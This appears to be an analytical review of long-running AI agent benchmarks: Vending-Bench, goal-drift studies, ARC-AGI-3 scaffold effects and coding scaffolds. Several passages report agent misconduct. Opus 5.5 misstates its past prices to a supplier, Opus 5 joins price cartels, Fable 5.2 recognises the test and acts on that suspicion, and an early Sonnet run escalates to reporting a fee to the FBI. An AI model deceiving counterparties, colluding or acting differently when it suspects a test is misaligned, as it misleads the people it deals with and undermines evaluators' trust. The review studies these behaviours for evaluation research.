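Most of the breakdowns began when an agent ordered a restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the restock failed, and the agent concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, which it had no means of doing. It then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and answered each reminder by insisting that the business was dead. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent announced its tool calls in prose instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded a refund for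 goods that had arrived, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

There is only weak evidence that agents fail because their memory fills up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and the correlation between the two dates across the nine models was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. A full memory could still contribute to failure, because the agent then loses its oldest material on every turn, and the harm could take a while to appear.

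These failures show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unreliable at running a vending machine, not that it was unable to run one. A single run would have made it look either good at the job or hopeless. In its best run, it tracked stock and average sales, and it noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the person never did. The initial error looks like a spurious failure, since a sentence in the prompt about delivery times might have prevented it. The failure to recover is harder to excuse, because the agent only had to check the inventory again later.

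Pokémon games have been another long test, and the amount of help given to models has varied even more. In February 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet images of the screen, a basic memory and functions for pressing buttons, and it won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, but its scaffold supplied map information from the game's memory and separate agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles, so the two results don't show which model played better. By 2026, newer models were completing Pokémon games from screen images alone.

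In the AI Village, which started in April 2025, several agents each had a computer and shared a group chat. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, and they raised about $2,000 in a month. Viewers could write to the agents in the chat, so the agents were not left entirely to themselves.

### Current models stay on task but leave money behind

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced its first test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The models also get more help, with better tools for notes and reminders and a prompt that states exactly how they will be scored: "solely on your bank account balance".

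The best models now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deteriorating. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. The better tools and clearer goal could explain some of the improvement over 2025, but results within the new test show that much of it comes from the models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537.

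These scores could still be much higher. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. No person has earned this in the test, so the estimate is a weaker comparison than the five-hour human run in the original, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra reaches about a quarter of what is possible. The best models tend to be good at getting low prices from suppliers, either by negotiating persistently or by searching more widely. Staying on task for a year, which every model failed to do in early 2025, no longer seems to be their main obstacle.

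Some models get those low prices dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Its predecessor, Opus 5, proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other agents. The prompt counts only the final balance, so this behaviour doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

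Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report by 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. If the suspicion caused the caution, Fable's score is better evidence of how it behaves in a test it recognises than of how well it can run a business. But the suspicion may not have caused the caution.

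Testing models with real money avoids the problem of a fake world but creates other problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models came up with their own businesses and tried to make a profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, payment processing, web hosting, a browser and email, and could create sub-agents. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while a shop for same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

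This is weak evidence that the models can't run a business. Few new companies make a profit in their first 77 hours. Over so short a period, an agent can rank well by spending little, and one that did nothing would have beaten all the models.

### A goal under competing pressure

The vending machine agents had one goal, and no one argued against it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested an agent that did face opposition. They told it to manage a simulated investment fund, either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and designed the stocks so that each served one goal at the expense of the other. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the goal it had not been given, without ever ordering it to switch.

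The main score measures drift by comparing two runs. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

When the prompt stated only that the goal was profit, all four models drifted substantially over 30 simulated quarters, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt included two more sentences, which said that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on it and ignore emissions. The drift in the first test therefore mostly reflected how the models interpreted the goal. A fund manager who hears from stakeholders about contaminated groundwater might reasonably think that "maximise profits" has limits. The most effective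 messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest.

In a harder version, the agent's real goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch back and sell the polluting stocks. With the stronger prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new money into the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, some of which exceeded 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, even without hostile messages.

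Claude's result is impressive for a 2024 model, but the scaffold gave it trading tools and repeatedly reminded it to invest most of its budget, so it was not working from a single statement of the goal. In the hardest condition, after 64 quarters of profit-seeking followed by hostile messages, Claude bought the right stocks but left many of the wrong ones unsold. A separate score for this inaction, which compares the share of wrong stocks left at the end with the share in an undisturbed run, reached 0.72.

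### The pull of earlier actions

Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for why longer runs caused more drift. The first was that the goal was too far back in the context. But most of the drift went away when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated to the same length, so distance wasn't the main cause. They also tested whether a complicated portfolio was the cause, by keeping the agent's portfolio but emptying its context before the switch. Drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase, so the portfolio didn't explain it either.

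That leaves the record of the agent's own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with random strings, agents became more likely to continue producing nonsense as the number of examples grew. The models that did this most also tended to drift most in the original test, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. This looks a lot like the GPT-2 alphabet example, in that a long run of similar steps makes another similar step more likely, whatever the initial instruction.

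Newer models resist ordinary pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the pressure test with models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps except in the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison. But when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, the newer model often continued in the wrong direction, as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning did. In the hardest version of the test, with a long first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within ten steps.

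Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. Ambiguity in the prompt explains some of these failures. GPT-5-mini fell short until the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings, and then it followed the goal consistently. Other models changed little with the clearer prompt, so ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for their failures. In a second simulation, where the agent sorted patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well from the inherited history, perhaps because the task was simpler.

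A model's record of its own actions can also mislead it. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the original prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while Claude with reasoning usually succeeded. All the models could follow an emissions goal if they started with one. A failure late in a long run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless it also fails the same step with a clean context.

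### Keeping a loop on course with subgoals

Instead of clearing the context, a scaffold can keep putting the goal back into it in a more useful form. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SELFGOAL*, do this with a tree of subgoals that the model writes for itself. The main goal is the root, and each turn has three stages:

1. The model reads the current situation and picks the most useful subgoals from the ends of the branches.
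2. The scaffold adds those subgoals to the prompt, and the model acts.
3. The model breaks the chosen subgoals into more specific ones in light of what happened, and the scaffold adds any that are not too similar to those already there.

The tree stops growing after several rounds with nothing new. In an auction, for example, a bidder with little money left might select "watch for bargains", because "earn more money" is too vague and "bid on the most expensive item" would be bad advice.

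Yang and colleagues tested this subgoal-tree method on four bargaining and strategy games with seven models, all now old. It usually beat four other methods of planning or learning from experience. In the auction, GPT-3.5's skill rating rose from 22.9 with a plain reason-and-act loop to 27.4, and GPT-4's rose from 36.5 to 39.0, although another method gave GPT-4 almost the same rating. On a set of simulated science tasks, GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 20.7 to 24.3 out of 100. Adding detail to the tree did not always help, because too many similar subgoals made the useful ones harder to find.

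The method requires about five times as much computation as the plain loop, and the extra computation alone might explain some of the gain. It also adds planning calls, so it goes beyond minimal scaffolding, though all the advice still comes from a model. GPT-3.5 played better with a tree written by GPT-4 than with its own, so at least part of its weakness was in working out what to aim for.

None of these games tested whether the tree prevents drift over tens of thousands of tokens. It might, because each turn would begin with a fresh and relevant version of the goal. But the model generates the subgoals while reading its own history, so the tree could preserve any mistake already in that history.

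## Why did scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 depend so much on the scaffold?

An agent can fail because it has lost the record of what it worked out, as well as because a long record of its own actions has misled it. This happened on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. The best language models scored 0.5% or less at launch. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one simple scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same games.

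### Games with no stated rules or goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and there are no words, numbers or familiar symbols as clues. In the game ar25, for example, a key press moves one shape to the left and its mirror image to the right. The second level adds a mirror line that can itself move.

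ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models, which means sending the games to those companies' servers. It reserves the other 55, which are fully private, for a competition. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable, though people have often compared them.

Ten members of the public tried each game during development. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them solved every level the first time they saw it. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement does not mean that a typical person can.

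### A score for efficiency

The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes someone near the middle as the human baseline, such as the third of five. The score for a game with five levels is then:

```
level score = (human actions / agent's actions)^2
game score  = (1 x level 1 + 2 x level 2 + ... + 5 x level 5) / 15
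```

A level that the agent does not complete scores zero. An agent gets a little extra credit for beating the human baseline, but its game score can never exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. (The paper uses five levels in its formula, although it elsewhere sets a minimum of six per game. More levels would change the weights but not the principle.)

Squaring makes the rule very strict. An agent that solves all five levels of a game but takes four times as many actions as the human baseline scores (1/4)², or 6.25%, on each level and for the game as a whole. An agent that solves only the first level, but does so as efficiently as a person, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. The agent that worked out the whole game scores lower, even though ARC Prize designed the first level as an easy tutorial. In one public game, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level.

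ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that would have needed six times the human number gets no score for that level and doesn't reach the next one.

These choices make sense for a test of how efficiently an agent learns, because they penalise trying everything until something works. But they also mean that a model can solve part of a game and still score close to zero. For example, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ar25 and scored 0.15% for the game.

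### Near zero at the launch

The official prompt was five sentences long. It began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences asked for an exact action, explained that the scaffold would execute the last action in the reply, and told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The scaffold gave the model no tools and no advice about the games.

On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Press reports from the time give slightly different figures.

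Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. One, from a group at Duke University, let the model run Python code on the history of its own game, so it could look up and compare earlier grids instead of rereading everything. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without it.

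ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids and send valid actions, because otherwise no scaffold could have produced 97.1%. This seems right. ARC Prize also concluded that custom scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games and are therefore not a useful way to measure general progress. Its own example partly contradicts this, because the scaffold carried over to at least one new game, TR87, which was not one of the three the researchers had worked on, before failing on another.

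A better reason to keep custom scaffolds off the official leaderboard was that an engineer can put any amount of the solution into them. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a scaffold that replays moves recorded from people and scores 100% on the public games.

### ARC Prize's diagnosis from 160 replays

In the spring, ARC Prize looked more closely at two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff collected 160 replays of public games that included the models' reasoning. They wrote down the correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

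Most often, a model noticed what an action did without working out what the action was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint. But it never formed a plan to rotate the container and dip it to copy the target pattern.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the rules of those games. Solving a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match and push shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

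The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 thought of more possibilities, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, it correctly described the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate "analysis mode" and asked for more explicit descriptions. This weakens the comparison, because those descriptions may not match its reasoning in the scored runs.

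ARC Prize treated all of this as evidence about the models. The first sign that the scaffold was also partly responsible came on 1 June, in the testing notes to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which announced a record score of 1.5%. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, tended to reply with a bare action such as "ACTION1". The scaffold carried these replies forward to the next turn, but they gave the model nothing to learn from.

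ARC Prize therefore rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite models to leave themselves context. It had already tested six models and did not retest them, because that would have cost about $40,000. The launch scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore come from a prompt that ARC Prize found was limiting them.

### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

Even with the new prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games in July, though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official scaffold.

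One reason was that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's models reason in private before they reply, and only the reply stayed in the context. For example, on its thirtieth turn, the model might reason at length, conclude that a certain key rotates the container, and reply with that key and a few words. On the next turn, it can see the grids, the key and those few words, but not the reasoning behind them, so it has to work out the game again before every move.

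The other was truncation, in which the scaffold deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, only about 42 grids fit. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions. Even a model that played as well as a person would start to lose its first observations before finishing a level of that length.

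OpenAI changed both features, keeping the private reasoning in the context between turns and replacing truncation with summaries (compaction), as it does in its own products. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to interpret each game from scratch. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's play logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

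Neither change gave the model tools, advice or any knowledge of the games, so this is unusually clear evidence that the official scaffold was lowering its score. OpenAI made the changes one after the other and saw an improvement from each, but published a score only for the two together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score, though ARC Prize's later tests support the same conclusion.

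The discovery casts doubt on part of the diagnosis from the replays. ARC Prize described GPT-5.5 as reopening questions it had already considered, which is what we would expect from a model that loses its reasoning after every move. The confident errors of Opus 4.7 are harder to blame on forgetting, but it may have played a part, because a short note such as "click teleports the character" can look like an established fact once the weak evidence for it is gone. Nobody seems to have checked this by analysing the same models again with their reasoning retained.

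### ARC Prize's reply, and a confusion of test sets

ARC Prize first answered that its official scores use a standard set-up, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet then drew a more useful distinction. He said official scores could not use scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or with knowledge of its format built in, but could use general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet accepted that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost clearly.

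According to The Decoder, the remaining dispute is whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude. That matters because an identical interface is fair only if it suits the models about equally well, and this one may not have.

However, the headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 is unsupported, because it compared scores from different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier came from the semi-private games. In the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

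ARC Prize has contradicted itself about whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as intentionally easier. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder and says models are expected to score higher on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores fit the paper's description, as do those of Opus 4.8, which scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones. The policy may reflect the results of newer models, but it doesn't explain the change. Until ARC Prize explains it, it is safest not to use a score on one set to predict a score on the other.

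### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

When OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Standard" scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The "Provider Adapter" uses the context features offered by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction, the same two features as in OpenAI's July experiment.

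ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
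| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. ARC Prize generally runs each setting only once, so the differences between scores of 98.0% and 99.9% mean little. Effort made a very large difference in the Standard scaffold, presumably because a model that has to reconstruct its understanding before each move gains much more from more reasoning.

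Astra got better results with the Provider Adapter and also solved games more efficiently. On the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both scaffolds, including public games, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

Surprisingly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard column with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%). ARC Prize does not explain this. Perhaps a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard scaffold keeps. At low effort, it may reason briefly in private, where the scaffold discards it, and then leave only a short note. This would fit the bare actions that ARC Prize noticed in June, but it is only a guess, and some of the difference could be chance. Comparing the length of the notes at the two settings would be an easy first test.

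In its best notes, Astra recorded where objects were, which rules it had found and what it planned to do, using a compact shorthand it invented for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to coloured mechanisms. Astra could reach 62.7% in a scaffold that discarded its reasoning because it had written down enough of what it needed.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. Models that understood a game's mechanics generally played it about as efficiently as people or better, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay well ahead in efficiency even after models could solve the games.

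Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as though both came from the same test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. In the official minimal scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in two months, and the new context features can't explain it.

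ARC Prize now reports the two conditions under separate labels. It holds that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games in the Standard scaffold, and that the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. One problem with the first claim is that the human testers were never in the Standard condition. They had no scratchpad or code, but they did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

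### What coding tools added

Scaffolds with coding tools raised scores further, mostly on the public games. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding program. All four could write and run code and keep files throughout a game. They differed in what the prompt required:

- The first version kept a description of the game's rules in words.
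- The second also had to write a program that simulated the game.
- The third was told at intervals to simplify that program.
- The fourth also had to check the program by replaying every recorded move and comparing its predictions with what had really happened.

Rodionov ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two effort levels, with one attempt per game in each condition. Every version of the scaffold scored higher with the stronger model and with more effort, and these gains were often larger than the differences between versions. The version with checking always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. GPT-5.5 scored lower when it had to write a simulator without the simplification and checking steps than when it wrote a description in words.

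GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of the public games with the checking version and scored about 99%. At maximum effort, it also completed every level with the version that only required it to describe the rules, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So this model did not need the elaborate requirements to solve the games. Code, lasting files, and Codex's handling of context (including the two settings from OpenAI's experiment) were probably more important, and all the versions shared them.

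GPT-5.6 Sol has therefore scored 13.3%, 38.3% and about 99% on the same 25 games with different scaffolds. Rodionov notes that the model is newer than the games, so they might have been in its training data. That would make the 99% weaker evidence that the model can learn something new, but it would not easily explain the difference between scaffolds, since the model had the same training in all of them.

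Opus 5 shows a similar jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an official score of 30.16% at high effort, the only effort level tested because time was short. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for the same model in a scaffold with ordinary file and command-line tools. The scaffold saves the current grid in one file and adds it to a log in another. The model can search the log and write scripts to test its ideas. Strands also mentions a score of 100% for Opus 5 in a scaffold from NVIDIA. These developers were promoting their own software and presumably used the public games, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 30.16%.

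Some of the newer scaffolds need little advice about the games. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) replaced a system of several cooperating agents with one agent and a single page of instructions, and improved on earlier trade-offs between score and cost. Other systems adapt the scaffold to each game automatically. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports that letting an agent revise its scaffold between attempts at a game improved results by 80% over spending the same budget on repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold. Because the budgets were the same, extra attempts alone can't explain the gain.

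Results from the ARC Prize competition are better evidence about unseen games, because entrants could not see the games that decided the prizes. Their programs also had to run on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. According to ARC Prize (2026), it had already won a mid-year prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tested its ideas in short batches of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, so it still had them after its context filled up. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

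These entries weaken ARC Prize's early claim that engineered scaffolds fail on games their designers haven't seen. They don't weaken its broader concern, because all the entrants knew they were building for this type of game.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize's results for the year, announced on 4 December, still showed the gap between its two scaffolds. The Standard scores in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, as do the Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the scaffold. It is probably also a Provider Adapter score, because it is much higher than the model's Standard score.

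| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of scaffold changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the Standard scaffold, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead when each model uses its developer's own memory features. With those features, all three models score so close to the maximum that the games can barely distinguish them. The Standard scaffold still separates them clearly, though its scores partly reflect how well a model keeps notes for itself when nothing else is kept.

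ARC Prize's list of results puts all scores in a single column, which makes them easy to misread. GPT-5.6 is at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 is at 99.95% in September, but the list doesn't show that the scaffold changed between the two. Less capable models still score very low, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Grok 4.7 at 10.05%, though without labels it is hard to know how much of this is due to the scaffold.

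### What the near-zero scores were evidence of

The launch scores accurately measured what models did when only their visible replies carried their thinking from one move to the next. The models were partly responsible for their weak results, because even the original prompt told them that their whole reply would carry over, so they could have written down what they had learned. After ARC Prize spelled out this option, GPT-5.6 Sol used it poorly, while GPT-6 Astra used it well. Models' ability to keep useful notes seems to have improved a great deal during 2026.

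The low scores were poor evidence that models could not work out unfamiliar rules or plan a solution. Opus 4.6 did both on TR87 once it could search its own history with code. The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol is even stronger, because two general settings nearly tripled its score without giving it any information about the games. It scored 99% with coding tools, which shows that a system containing the model could solve every public game, although it is less clear how much of that ability belongs to the model.

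For most of the models tested at the launch, it is still unclear whether low scores reflect a missing ability or the scaffold. ARC Prize never repeated their official tests with the clearer prompt or with retained reasoning. Opus 4.6's zero on BP35 is somewhat better evidence of a missing ability than its zero on TR87 was, because it scored zero again in a second scaffold that had worked very well elsewhere. But that is still only two scaffolds, and its score on TR87 had also been zero after the first.

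## How much does the scaffold matter on other tasks?

The differences in score between scaffolds are unusually large on ARC-AGI-3. On coding tasks, strong models now score about as well in a minimal scaffold as in a commercial one. A controlled study of general-assistant questions found a 28-point gap between scaffolds for one model, but that figure depends heavily on a software error and a difference in tools.

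### Three scaffolds on general-assistant questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The questions came from the two easier of its three levels. Five models answered them in three scaffolds:

- The plain loop alternated reasoning and actions.
- The planner-actor-rater scaffold used one call to plan, another to act with tools, and a third to judge the answer and ask for more work if necessary.
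- The planner-then-executor scaffold had the model write a plan without tools, then started a fresh prompt to carry it out.

Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace registered the predictions before collecting the data.

The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder level. The figures in brackets leave out runs that ended in one particular software error.

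| Model | Plain loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, between 56% and 84%, appears only when the analysis drops the runs that ended in the software error. There were 314 of these, all Claude runs in the two structured scaffolds. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. Dropping them assumes that they would otherwise have gone as well as the rest, which is doubtful. The error tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the context, which happens in long runs and so perhaps on hard questions. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

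A bigger problem is that the plain loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with the plain loop therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the loop, as Starace acknowledges. The plain loop also made more tool calls on the harder level (22 per question, against 9 and 6), but a browser may need more calls to find the same page. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7's scores with them differed by only 1 to 4 points on the harder level.

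This affects the study's most surprising result. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, and rejected the prediction because Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on harder questions. That gain is measured against the baseline, which had different tools. The prediction may well have been right about the loop itself, because the weakest model was the most sensitive when we compare only the two scaffolds that shared their tools. With errors counted as wrong, Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 23 points on the easier level and 20 on the harder one, compared with 6 and 4 for Opus. Gemini fits this pattern slightly less well, with a difference of 11 points on the harder level.

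The registered plan also included extended reasoning, but Starace switched it off because its cost was unpredictable in pilot runs. A model that can't reason at length before it acts may benefit more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan. If so, the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on, but we can't tell from this study.

### Coding with one tool and 100 lines

The standard minimal scaffold for coding is mini-SWE-agent. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that mini-SWE-agent is roughly 100 lines long. It has one prompt template, a loop that stops at a limit on cost or steps, and one tool, a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, has 43 tools. Mini-SWE-agent has no sub-agents, lasting memory or permission system. It also has no way to shorten its history, so an attempt ends when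 the history no longer fits in the context window.

Most of these omissions lower benchmark scores only slightly, because a model with a command line can already search a project, edit files, run the tests and read the errors. Barbaste and colleagues argue that the larger systems differ mainly in safety, recovery, cost control and the ease of adding features, which matter to daily users but don't usually determine whether a patch passes its tests.

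*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a revised set of 642 software tasks. With the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K3 resolved 97.5%, GLM-5.3 95.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra 96.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Because the models differ as well as the scaffolds, these scores can't show how much a scaffold adds, but the minimal one evidently doesn't limit performance much.

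In a controlled comparison, Liu and Han (2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated many runs with nothing changed, which almost no earlier comparison had done. Repeats are needed to tell whether a five-point difference comes from the scaffold or from chance.

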